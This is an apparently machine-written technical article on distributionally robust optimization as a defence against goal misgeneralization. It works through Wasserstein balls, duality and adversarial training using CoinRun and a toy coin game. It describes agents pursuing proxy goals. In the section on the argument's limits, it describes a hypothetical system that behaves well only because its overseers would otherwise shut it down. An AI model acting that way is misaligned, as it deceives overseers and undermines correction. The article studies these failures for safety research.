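# Distributionally robust objectives as a defense against goal misgeneralization

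## Goal misgeneralization and the worst-case proposal

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained AI agent keeps its skills in new situations but acts as if pursuing a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO), a branch of optimization theory with roots in the 1950s, minimizes a model's worst-case expected loss over a given set of distributions. One proposed defense against goal misgeneralization is to use DRO to train the agent against the worst distribution it might plausibly face, so that a wrong goal produces a high loss while training can still correct it.

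### The CoinRun failure

The standard example of goal misgeneralization comes from CoinRun, a two-dimensional platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts at the left and dodges enemies and obstacles, and its only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, then tested it on levels where the coin was at a random reachable spot. The agent still crossed the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

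Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) reproduced the result in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that their agent earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible. Its reward therefore came mostly from bumping into the coin on the way. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin less often than an agent that could not see it would have, so training had given it at least some tendency to go toward the coin.

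The goal the agent was following instead has to be inferred. The test runs are consistent with both "go right" and "go to the wall". To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and the agent passed through it in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so the policy and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin.

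This kind of failure can also occur without reinforcement learning (training by reward). Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, each with exactly two unknowns for the model to ask about. Given an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, the model still asked the user "What's 6?" before answering.

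### Intended goals, proxy goals and distinguishing situations

The intended goal is the one the designers want the agent to pursue, and the training reward expresses it. A proxy goal is a different goal that produces nearly the same behavior in training but different behavior elsewhere. In CoinRun, the intended goal is to get the coin, and the proxy goal is to go right. A distinguishing situation is one where pursuing the proxy goal leads to poor performance on the intended goal, such as a level with the coin in the middle.

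In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) define the last notion exactly for game levels. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy (rule for choosing actions) that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. It is distinguishing, for a chosen margin C, if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best expected return under the intended goal. A policy's return is the reward it collects over an episode, with later reward counting for less. The definition treats the two goals unequally because training can discourage the proxy goal only in levels where pursuing it reduces the reward.

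Loss of skill is a different failure from goal misgeneralization, and Shah and colleagues show both in a single agent. It had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert bot through a three-dimensional world. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent navigated as well as ever and kept following the bot and collecting penalties, although it could observe the negative rewards. Because it was still skilled at following, it scored far worse than an agent acting at random.

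Langosco and colleagues turn this contrast into a formal test. They compare two explanations of an agent's path through a new environment. Either the agent is pursuing some reward function, or it is following a fixed rule that optimizes nothing. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the test reward is low and the goal-directed explanation makes the observed paths more probable on average. In a small grid world where they could compute both probabilities, the test assigned a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to a policy that walked to the goal's old location, and 0.07 to one that had memorized a route and then lost its way. The computation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and the choice of reward functions to consider is hard to justify. Shah and colleagues use a looser criterion that applies to any learning system. They require that the model could achieve the intended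 goal in the new setting, perhaps after a little tuning, but that its behavior there fits some other goal.

A misspecified reward is also a separate problem. It lets an agent score well while doing something its designers dislike, whereas an agent whose goal has misgeneralized scores badly on the reward it was trained with once the situation changes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the CoinRun reward was correct, since the agent received it if and only if it collected the coin. The paper also notes that both faults can occur together, when the training reward is imperfect and the agent departs further from it in deployment.

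### Why average-loss training lets a proxy goal through

Ordinary training minimizes average loss, or equivalently maximizes average reward, over the training distribution, so a mistake counts in proportion to how often the situation that causes it occurs. Suppose the return in every level lies between 0 and 1, and one training level in a thousand is distinguishing. A policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere, and fails completely in those rare levels, has an average return at most 0.001 below the optimum. Training never reaches the exact optimum, and a gap that small is easily lost in the remaining error. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the tolerance within which training finds the optimum, some policy within that tolerance pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and does badly on the intended one.

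If no training situation distinguishes the two goals, they tie exactly, and more training on the same situations cannot break the tie. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a lemma for this case. The lemma assumes that two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation, and that in some situation outside training, every policy optimal for the second goal does very badly by the first. Under these assumptions, a training procedure that may return any capable agent that behaves optimally in training may return one that misgeneralizes.

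Both results show only that the failure can happen. Whether it does depends on the inductive biases of the model and the training algorithm, which are their built-in tendencies to favor some solutions over others. Langosco and colleagues expect those biases to favor proxy goals quite often, because a proxy may rest on simpler features than the intended goal or may offer more frequent feedback. Behavior can also be consistent where the training objective leaves it open. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that their maze agents had largely consistent preferences among objects they had never had to choose between in training.

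The structure is easier to see in a much smaller game, where each level is a row of ten positions with a coin on one of them. The agent can see the coin and earns the reward only by stopping on it, not by walking over it. In training, the coin is always at position 10. An agent that has learned "get the coin" and one that has learned "go right" both stop there, so their training records are identical. A level with the coin at any other position is a distinguishing level, because the first agent stops at the coin while the second walks past it to the end of the row and earns nothing.

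### Training against the worst distribution

The change between training and deployment in these examples is a distribution shift: a difference in the situations the agent meets, or in how often they occur. DRO prepares for such shifts by replacing the single training distribution with a set of distributions, the ambiguity set. In symbols, it solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim Q}\,[\ell(\theta, Z)],$$

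where θ stands for the model's parameters, Z for a data point or a game level, ℓ for the loss and 𝒰 for the ambiguity set. The inner maximization picks the distribution Q on which the current model does worst, and the outer minimization looks for the model whose worst result is least bad. If 𝒰 holds only the training distribution, this is ordinary training. If 𝒰 holds every distribution over some collection of situations, the worst one puts all its weight on the single worst situation, however odd that situation may be. The useful cases lie in between.

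The idea comes from operations research. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. In 1973 Allen Soyster proposed protecting against the worst single outcome in a set, without using probabilities, but this can make decisions needlessly cautious. Sets of distributions that fix only a mean and a variance have a related weakness, because they include implausible distributions that share both numbers. From the 2010s researchers turned to sets of distributions close to the observed data, such as the ball of all distributions within a given transport distance of it. Transport distance measures how much probability mass has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another.

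AI safety researchers arrived at worst-case training by a different route. According to Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a 2018 blog post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on optimizing worst-case performance distinguished benign failures, in which a system stops behaving capably, from malign ones, in which it works capably toward an unintended objective. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a later post that builds on Christiano's ideas, describes the worrying case as a model that performs well in training but behaves unacceptably on some input in deployment. One response is adversarial training, in which a person or program searches for inputs that make the model fail and adds them to the training data. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues tried this on a filter meant to keep descriptions of injuries out of generated text, and built a tool to help people find its failures. The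 method is now common for language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates it effective at making them resist misuse, though not reliably robust.

Adversarial training and DRO both train the model on cases chosen to make it perform badly. DRO also specifies explicitly which cases count, which makes a guarantee possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues apply the worst-case idea directly to goal misgeneralization, using an adversary that selects game levels by regret, the shortfall from the best achievable result. Work on language models has so far had broader aims. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), for example, uses DRO to protect training on human preferences against distribution shift in general.

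### The argument for the defense

The case for using a robust objective against goal misgeneralization rests on four premises:

1. The ambiguity set covers deployment, so that the distribution the agent will meet is one of those it trained against.
2. The loss or reward is correct throughout the set, including in situations far from the original data.
3. Training finds a model whose worst case over the set is good.
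4. The price in ordinary performance is acceptable.

If the deployment distribution lies inside the uncertainty set, the expected loss in deployment cannot exceed the worst-case loss. So if training has made the worst-case loss small, and the loss correctly measures the intended goal, the agent will do well by that goal in deployment. An agent that followed a proxy goal could not keep its loss that low if it often faced situations where the proxy and the intended goal call for different actions. The drawbacks of worst-case training don't affect this argument, but they determine whether anyone would want to use the result.

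Coverage is the most obviously doubtful premise. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned before 2020 to arrange a user's meetings with friends, always in restaurants, and keeps booking tables during the pandemic. Few designers would have thought to include a pandemic in the training data. DRO is attractive partly because a set defined by distance can contain situations its designers never pictured, so nobody has to list them. But somebody still has to define the space in which the distances are measured, and training has to be able to reach the relevant parts of it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume no advance knowledge of the proxy goal, but they assume that once a search has found distinguishing levels, an agent can train in them, for example in a simulator.

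In a game, providing a correct reward takes almost no effort, because the program can give it wherever the coin lies. When people supply the feedback, it is much less clear whether the reward is correct. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues could not determine whether this was goal misgeneralization, because raters were instructed to put helpfulness first and may have rewarded such replies. Errors of this sort matter more in a worst-case search, because it looks for high loss and wrong feedback can produce high loss.

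The premise about training has two requirements. The inner search must find the distributions on which the model fails, and the outer search must find a model that performs acceptably on all of them. If the inner search misses every level with a displaced coin, the agent that goes right will look robust. The outer search can fail even if the inner search is perfect, because the lowest attainable worst-case loss may still be high, in which case the bound guarantees very little. Protecting against bad cases also sacrifices some ordinary performance, a tradeoff usually called conservatism. The sacrifice tends to grow with the set of distributions, so broader coverage tends to make it worse.

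Even when all four premises hold, the conclusion is only about behavior. The definition that Shah and colleagues use does not require a model to represent a goal, and a low worst-case loss does not reveal such a representation. They describe two hypothetical systems that act identically throughout training. One does the task as intended, and the other has a different goal but behaves well because its overseers would otherwise shut it down. Robust training would separate them only if the ambiguity set included a situation in which the second system acts differently and the loss reflects the difference.

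## The transport-distance ball and its guarantee

A transport-distance ball around the training data includes distributions with situations that never occurred in training. It can therefore include a coin at position 9 even though every training coin was at position 10.

### Distance, ball and worst-case loss

Think of two probability distributions as two piles of dirt with the same weight. In this picture, which Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019) use in their tutorial *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, the transport distance is the lowest total cost of reshaping one pile into the other. Write c(z, z′) for the transport cost, the price of moving one unit of mass from z′ to z. The transport distance between distributions Q and P is then

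$$W_c(Q,P)=\min_{\pi\in\Pi(Q,P)}\ \mathbb{E}_{(Z,Z')\sim\pi}\,[c(Z,Z')].$$

Here π is a transport plan, which specifies how much mass goes from each place to every other place. The set Π(Q, P) contains every plan that starts with exactly P and ends with exactly Q.

The formula takes a minimum because many plans can turn one distribution into the other. Suppose half the mass is at position 1 and half at position 10, and the target has half at position 2 and half at position 9. Moving the mass at 1 to 2 and the mass at 10 to 9 gives an average distance of 1. Moving the mass at 1 to 9 and the mass at 10 to 2 gives an average distance of 8. The transport distance is the minimum over all plans, which here is 1.

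Gaspard Monge began the theory of optimal transport in 1781, and Leonid Kantorovich formalized it in 1942. The usual modern version, the type-p Wasserstein distance, sets the transport cost to an ordinary distance raised to the power p and takes the p-th root of the total. The cost is the distance itself in type 1 and the squared distance in type 2, where one long move therefore adds more to the total than several short moves with the same combined length.

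Let P̂ be the empirical distribution, which puts equal weight on each training example. The ball of radius r around it, and the worst-case loss of a model with parameters θ, are

$$\mathcal{B}_r(\hat P)=\{Q: W_c(Q,\hat P)\le r\},\qquad R_r(\theta)=\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{B}_r(\hat P)}\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim Q}\,[\ell(\theta,Z)].$$

The symbol sup means the least upper bound, which is the maximum when one exists. DRO over the ball means finding the θ with the smallest R_r(θ).

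In the ten-position game, P̂ puts all its mass on position 10, so every transport plan moves mass from there. If the transport cost is the number of positions moved, the distance from P̂ to any other distribution is the coin's average distance from position 10 under that distribution. A coin that is always at position 9 gives a distance of 1, and a coin placed uniformly at random gives (0 + 1 + … + 9)/10 = 4.5. If the coin is at position 1 in a tenth of the levels and at position 10 in the rest, the distance is 0.9, slightly less than when the coin is always at position 9.

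The last case shows that transport distance trades off how much probability moves against how far it moves. Even a very small ball lets a little probability move anywhere. With a radius of 0.09, 1% of the coins can move all the way to position 1. In their 2019 tutorial, Kuhn and colleagues count this as an advantage, since the worst-case calculation then accounts for "black swans", rare and damaging events absent from the training data.

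Now let the loss be 0 if the agent stops on the coin and 1 if it does not. The agent that goes right has a loss of 1 whenever the coin is not at position 10. The shortest move that makes it fail is from position 10 to position 9, a transport distance of 1 per unit of probability. For a radius r of at most 1, the worst distribution puts a share r of the coins at position 9, and the worst-case loss is r. For any larger radius, it is 1. The agent that gets the coin has a worst-case loss of 0 at every radius. Both agents have the same loss in ordinary training, but their worst-case losses differ by r when r is at most 1.

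### Putting a price on movement

The grid example is easy to solve because it has only one training situation and few places to which probability can move. In general, the ball contains infinitely many distributions, and even computing the distance between two distributions can be intractable. Duality avoids this problem by replacing the limit on how far probability can move with a penalty for moving it.

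We can think of an adversary who picks the worst distribution in the ball by sending the mass at each training point to one or more destinations. The adversary wants the average loss at the destinations to be as high as possible while the average transport cost stays within the budget r. All the training points share this budget, so the adversary has to weigh each move against the others.

Now remove the budget and charge the adversary γ for each unit of transport cost, where γ is zero or more. Nothing ties the training points together any longer, and the adversary can deal with them one at a time. Starting from a training point z₀, the best it can achieve is

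$$\varphi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)=\sup_{z}\ \{\ell(\theta,z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\}.$$

An adversary who respects the original budget pays at most γr in total. Its average loss before payment is therefore at most γr plus the average of φ_γ over the training data. This holds at every price, so each price gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Under mild conditions on the loss, the lowest of these bounds is exact:

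$$R_r(\theta)=\inf_{\gamma\ge 0}\ \Big\{\gamma r+\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\hat P}\,[\varphi_\gamma(\theta;Z)]\Big\}.$$

For type-p distances the radius enters this formula as r to the power p, because the price applies to the cost before the root.

The search over distributions is now a search around each data point, plus a search over the single number γ. We can check this with the agent that goes right. From position 10, the adversary can leave the coin where it is and gain 0, or move it to position 9 and gain 1 − γ. Moving it further increases the transport distance but not the loss. So φ_γ is 1 − γ when γ is below 1, and 0 otherwise. With r below 1, γr + φ_γ falls as γ rises to 1 and increases after that. Its minimum, at γ = 1, is r, which matches the direct calculation. At γ = 1, the adversary gains 0 whether it moves a coin one step or leaves it alone, which is consistent with moving only a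 share r of the coins.

The bound is valid even when the penalty γ is badly chosen, which is useful when the best γ can't be found exactly. For example, with r = 0.5 and γ = 2, the formula gives a bound of 1, which is valid but higher than necessary.

For some losses, the dual also leads to a practical solution method. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, showed that if the loss is the maximum of finitely many concave functions, the worst-case problem becomes a finite convex program, which standard software can solve to high precision. Previous methods used global search, which took a lot of computation and was not guaranteed to find the optimum. The convex approach is not practical for deep networks, and for them the search around each data point remains difficult.

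### Slopes and penalties

A simpler bound needs no search at all. Suppose the loss changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two data points. The smallest such L is the loss function's Lipschitz constant, in effect its steepest slope. An adversary who can move the mass by r on average can then raise the average loss by at most Lr:

$$R_r(\theta)\le \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\hat P}\,[\ell(\theta,Z)]+rL.$$

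The bound holds for the type-1 ball and also for the other types, because their balls of the same radius are smaller. Kuhn and colleagues show in their 2024 survey that the bound is exact for the type-1 ball if the loss is convex in the data and the data can take any value in ordinary space. In other cases it can be far too high. The loss of the agent that goes right jumps from 0 to 1 over one step, so L = 1 and the bound is r. This is exact up to a radius of 1, but at a radius of 4.5 the bound is 4.5, which is useless because the loss never exceeds 1. Finding L can also be computationally hard, even for some simple convex losses.

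The Lipschitz bound has the form of regularization, the common practice of adding a penalty to the training loss to discourage overfitting. In some linear models the two coincide. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2019), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, studied regression models that predict an output from a weighted sum of inputs, with weights w. For several standard losses, and with data free to take any value, DRO over the ball is the same problem as minimizing

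$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(w)+rL\,\|w\|_*,$$

where ℓᵢ(w) is the loss on example i and L is the steepest slope of the loss as a function of the prediction error. The size of the weights, ‖w‖₎ in words the dual norm, depends on how the transport cost measures changes in the inputs.

This equivalence holds when changing an output has infinite transport cost, so the adversary can alter only the inputs. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues find that assumption odd for ordinary regression, where recorded outputs are often noisy. It suits the coin game better, since moving the coin doesn't change the rule for earning the reward. The equivalence is also a reason to keep expectations modest, because in these models, training against the worst distribution in the ball gives the same solution as a familiar penalty on large weights.

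For more general models the link holds approximately, at small radii. Take a ball of type 2 and a loss that varies smoothly with the data and does not grow too fast. The 2024 survey by Kuhn and colleagues gives the expansion

$$R_r(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\hat P}\,[\ell(\theta,Z)]+r\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\hat P}\,\|\nabla_z\ell(\theta,Z)\|_*^2}+o(r),$$

where the gradient measures how fast the loss changes as the data point changes, and o(r) stands for terms that become negligible next to r as the radius shrinks. A small ball therefore penalizes models whose loss is steep around the training points.

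The small-radius penalty is weakest when a proxy goal fits the training data perfectly, which is also when goal misgeneralization is hardest to detect. Suppose the coin can lie anywhere on the line from 1 to 10, and the loss is the squared distance between the coin and the place where the agent stops. With the coin at x, the agent that goes right has loss (10 − x)². At the training point, x = 10, both the loss and its slope are zero, so the penalty term vanishes. The worst-case loss over the type-2 ball is r², which is only 0.01 at a radius of 0.1. The penalty also vanishes whenever a smooth, nonnegative loss reaches zero at a training point that has room to vary in every direction, because a smooth function is flat at such a minimum.

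### Training with perturbed examples

Adversarial training usually limits how far each example can move. It minimizes the average, over training points, of the highest loss within a distance ε of each point. A transport ball limits only the average movement, so the adversary can leave most examples alone and move a few of them a long way. In the original ten-position game, a limit of 0.5 per level leaves every coin in place, because the nearest free position is one step away, so the agent that goes right has an adversarial loss of 0. A ball of radius 0.5 lets the adversary move half of the coins one step, which raises the loss to 0.5.

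Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, turned the dual form into a training method for neural networks. They fix the price γ instead of the radius and minimize the average of φ_γ. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Draw a training example z₀.
2. Starting from z₀, change the example by gradient ascent to raise ℓ(θ, z) − γc(z, z₀), and call the result ẑ.
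3. Update the parameters θ by an ordinary gradient step on the loss at ẑ.

The third step can ignore the dependence of ẑ on θ because, at a maximum, a small change in ẑ has no first-order effect on the value. The gradient at ẑ is therefore the gradient of φ_γ. The method took five to ten times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other kinds of adversarial training. In classification, the researchers treat examples with different labels as infinitely far apart, so the adversary alters only the input.

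The second step is easy if the loss is smooth in the data and the penalty γ is large enough compared with the loss's curvature. The penalty for moving a data point then outweighs any upward curvature in the loss, so the adversary's objective has a single peak. Gradient ascent finds that peak quickly, and the whole procedure converges about as fast as standard training. A large γ corresponds to a small radius, so the result applies to small perturbations.

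Sinha and colleagues also tested the idea in reinforcement learning, using a simulated agent that keeps a pole upright on a moving cart. During training, the method replaced the next state with a nearby one that gave less reward, again with a penalty that grew with the size of the change. Both the standard and the robust agent balanced the pole for practically all of the 400 steps in the original simulation. When the researchers doubled the pole's mass, the standard agent lasted 150 steps on average and the robust one 334. With the pole at half its length the figures were 245 and 400, and with gravity five times as strong they were 190 and 399. These large gains were in skill, since keeping the pole upright was the right aim in every version and the experiment contained no proxy goal that could diverge from it. The agents also chose their actions from a table of 450 states, so the result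 is not evidence about deep networks.

If a deep network uses rectified linear units, a common component whose output has a kink at zero, finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Networks with smooth components still need a high penalty on perturbations. In an experiment on handwritten digits, the single-peak condition held for 98% of the training examples. When the researchers lowered the penalty to allow larger perturbations, the condition failed for more than 10%. They describe their method as a heuristic in that range, like competing methods, and it did worse than some of them against large perturbations.

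For a proxy goal, the penalty γ can matter even more than these results suggest. In the squared-loss version of the game, with squared distance as the transport cost, the adversary tries to maximize (1 − γ)(x − 10)². If γ is above 1, the maximum is at x = 10, so the coin stays put and the robust update is identical to the ordinary one. If γ is below 1, the adversary does best by moving the coin to position 1, but gradient ascent that starts exactly at position 10 never moves, because the slope there is zero. A small random push at the start would solve this in one dimension, though not necessarily in a complicated environment. Sinha and colleagues prove a general version of the first case. Where their single-peak condition holds, the average movement is zero exactly when the loss is flat at almost every data point. Real networks seldom reach a loss of exactly zero, so some slope usually remains,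 but nothing ensures that it points toward a distinguishing situation.

### Pressure on the proxy goal and coverage of deployment

A small ball can discourage a proxy goal even if it doesn't contain the deployment distribution. In the original game, where the loss is 0 or 1, any positive radius makes the agent that goes right score worse than the agent that gets the coin. The training objective therefore favors the second agent, even if the radius is 0.5 and the deployment distribution, where the coin is placed uniformly, is at distance 4.5.

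However, training may end before the agent learns to stop at coins in every position. Once the agent stops at coins on position 9, the adversary has to move coins to position 8, which is twice as far, so it can move only half as many. If the radius is r and the nearest coin position at which an agent fails is d steps from position 10, the agent's worst-case loss is r/d, or 1 if r is larger than d. With a radius of 0.1, an agent that fails only from position 5 downward has a worst-case loss of 0.02. Training that gets only within 0.02 of the optimum can end with this agent.

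The table compares four agents at two radii. The last column gives their average loss when the coin is equally likely to be at any position.

| Positions where the agent gets the coin | Worst-case loss, r = 0.5 | Worst-case loss, r = 4.5 | Loss with a uniformly placed coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 only ("go right") | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 6 to 10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 2 to 10 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
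| All ("get the coin") | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At the smaller radius, the first three agents all have a higher loss in deployment than their worst-case loss. This is consistent with the guarantee, which covers only distributions in the ball, because the uniform deployment distribution lies outside it. At a radius of 4.5, the uniform distribution lies on the ball's edge, and the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the deployment loss in every row.

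An agent trained with the smaller ball might still learn to get the coin everywhere. "Stop at the coin" may be a simpler rule than "stop at the coin if it is near the end, and otherwise keep going", and a learning algorithm that favors simple rules would settle on it. This good outcome would come from the algorithm's inductive biases, and the ball's guarantee would not cover it.

A high worst-case loss also does not show that the ball includes distributions far from the training data. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an example in which all the data lie at a single point on a line segment, and the loss is 0 there and 1 everywhere else. At any positive radius, the adversary can move all the mass slightly, so the worst-case loss is 1. The same happens in the coin game if coins can lie at any point on the line and the agent that goes right misses every displaced one. Training would strongly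 penalize that agent at any positive radius. But an agent that learned to catch only coins very close to position 10 would avoid most of this penalty at very small radii, even though a uniformly placed coin would be 4.5 away from that position on average.

### The ceiling and the sampling guarantee

Let P* be the distribution the model meets in deployment. In symbols, the guarantee behind the defense is

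$$P^*\in\mathcal{B}_r(\hat P)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim P^*}\,[\ell(\theta,Z)]\le R_r(\theta).$$

The guaranteed upper bound holds for every θ at the same time, so it still holds for the one that training selects. But selection distorts the ordinary training loss. Among many candidate models, the one with the lowest training loss usually owes part of its score to luck and tends to do worse on new data, an effect called the optimizer's curse.

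A ceiling is informative only when it is low. At a radius of 4.5, the agent that goes right has a ceiling of 1, which adds no information because the loss can never exceed 1. The agent that fails only at position 1 has a ceiling of 0.5 but a deployment loss of 0.1, so a designer who saw only the ceiling would badly underrate it. A low ceiling would be strong evidence, though. Position 1, the farthest, is nine steps away, so at this radius any agent that always fails at some position has a worst-case loss of at least 4.5/9 = 0.5. If an agent either always succeeds or always fails at each position, a ceiling below 0.5 would prove that it gets the coin everywhere.

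We still need to know whether the ball contains P*. The classical theorems answer this only when deployment follows the same distribution as the training data. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn assume that the N training examples are independent draws from a distribution P, and that extreme values are rare under P, which is automatic if the possible situations are bounded. The empirical distribution then gets close to P as N grows. For any small probability β, they can choose a radius that shrinks as N grows and at which the ball contains P with probability at least 1 − β. With at least that probability, then, the ceiling applies and the selected model's true loss under P is no higher than its worst-case loss over the ball.

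This theorem deals with sampling error, the gap between a finite sample and the distribution it came from. The coin game has no sampling error because every level that the training process could produce, including every training level, has its coin at position 10. P̂ and P are therefore identical, and a radius of zero is enough. The theorem then correctly implies that the agent that goes right has zero loss on levels from P, but it does not apply to levels with the coin somewhere else.

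Some results do allow for a changed distribution. Sinha and colleagues bound the worst-case loss over a ball around P itself, which covers any deployment distribution within the chosen radius of P. With high probability, the bound is

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_c(Q,P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim Q}\,[\ell(\theta,Z)]\ \le\ \gamma r+\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\hat P}\,[\varphi_\gamma(\theta;Z)]+\text{error},$$

where the error term shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. It also grows with the complexity of the class of models, and for deep networks it can be prohibitively large. The researchers left it out when they plotted their certificates, and they warn that the bounds may be too loose for security-critical use. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues also point to work by Jaeho Lee and Maxim Raginsky on domain adaptation, where training and test data come from different distributions.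 In all of this work, the shift still has to fit within the radius.

For a type-p Wasserstein distance, the triangle inequality separates the two sources of error:

$$W(P^*,\hat P)\ \le\ W(P^*,P)+W(P,\hat P).$$

A radius as large as the right-hand side is enough for the ball to include the deployment distribution. More training data reduces the second term, the sampling error, but not the first, the distance between the training and deployment environments. For a uniformly placed coin, that distance is 4.5 however many levels the agent trains on. The training levels contain no information about this distance, so designers have to estimate it from what they know or assume about deployment.

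## Which changes the transport cost treats as small

So far, the transport cost has been one unit for each position a coin moves. Choosing a different transport cost can change whether the same deployment distribution falls inside a ball of the same radius.

### The price of a displaced coin

Suppose the transport cost of moving the coin is 20, however far it moves. A ball of radius 1 lets the adversary move at most one coin in twenty, so the agent that goes right has a worst-case loss of only 0.05. If the transport cost is 1 instead, the same radius lets the adversary move every coin, and the worst-case loss is 1. The table compares these fixed costs with the original cost per position, all at a radius of 1.

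| Transport cost of moving a coin | Worst-case loss, "go right" | Worst-case loss, agent that fails only at position 1 | Distance to a uniformly placed coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per position moved | 1.00 | 0.11 | 4.5 |
| 20 for any move | 0.05 | 0.05 | 18 |
| 1 for any move | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.9 |

When the transport cost grows with distance, an agent that fails only at distant coin positions scores much better than the one that goes to the right. With a flat transport cost, the two tie, and only an agent that gets the coin at every position scores higher.

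When the agent sees a screen and the transport cost counts changed pixels, moving the coin across a plain background has about the same cost wherever it ends up, because the move erases the coin in one place and draws it in another. Pixel distance is also a poor guide to which changes matter. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, then added imperceptible random noise that changed the original photograph by the same total amount. The coin is a small object on the game screen, and Tramèr and colleagues expect the same problem in any image collection with small objects, because a small total change is enough to cover the object.

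The effect of the transport cost for moving a coin also depends on the transport costs of other changes. Suppose the agent also loses the level whenever an enemy stands in a slightly different place, and that moving an enemy has a transport cost of 1, compared with 20 for moving a coin. With a radius of 0.5, moving enemies raises the average loss by 0.5, while moving coins raises it by 0.025. The worst-case distribution therefore changes only where enemies stand. Training on it improves the agent's handling of enemies but doesn't correct the proxy goal until failures caused by enemies have become rare.

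### What happens to the label when the input moves

In supervised learning, a data point is an input x with a label y. The usual transport cost, which Sinha and colleagues also chose for classification, makes changing the label infinitely expensive:

$$c\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\begin{cases}d(x,x')^2 & \text{if } y=y',\\ \infty & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where d is some distance between inputs. The adversary can move the input as far as its budget allows, and the old label goes with it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give two reasons for this convention. It tends to make the mathematics easier, and it expresses trust in the process that generates the label once the input is known. The second reason is sound only for moves that leave the correct label unchanged. After any other move, a trustworthy process would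 have produced a different label.

In imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy recorded actions, a label carried along with a changed screen can teach the agent the wrong action. In the ten-position game, a recording of an expert who walks to the coin contains ten screens, one for each position of the expert, all with the coin at position 10. The recorded action is "go right" on the first nine screens and "stop" on the last. Suppose the adversary moves the coin to position 9 on the screen where the expert stands at position 9. The correct action is now "stop", but the label is still "go right".

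An agent that gets the coin stops on this altered screen, and the loss counts that as an error. Altering a screen this way has a transport cost of one unit, so a radius of 0.1 allows it on a tenth of the data, and this agent's worst-case loss is at least 0.1. The agent that goes right matches every recorded action wherever the coin is, so its worst-case loss is 0 at every radius. Robust training would therefore teach the agent the proxy goal of going right and ignoring the coin, while ordinary training favors neither goal. This conclusion follows from the definitions, not from experiments on trained agents.

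A simulator avoids the problem because it recomputes the reward after the coin has moved. In imitation learning, the equivalent would be asking the expert again about each altered screen. Both remedies need correct feedback for situations outside the original data, which may not be available.

Liang (2022), in *Blessings and Curses of Covariate Shifts*, analyzes an adversary that changes only the inputs, while a fixed rule labels them. The best predictor is then the same for every distribution of inputs, so the worst-case search cannot make a wrong rule optimal. Liang also asks whether the adversary's choices help a learner whose original data contain no information about some directions, much as the training levels contain none about coins elsewhere. In idealized linear models, they help in regression, where they quickly approach the best possible experimental design for further learning.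 In classification, they approach the hardest design, and the learner gets stuck. Correct labels are therefore necessary here, but they don't guarantee that the worst-case inputs are useful for learning.

### Robust classifiers that ignore relevant changes

Studies of image classifiers from 2019 and 2020 support the concern that an example can keep its old label after a move that changes the correct one. They tested adversarial training and related defenses, not transport balls, but these defenses also assume that a small move leaves the correct label unchanged.

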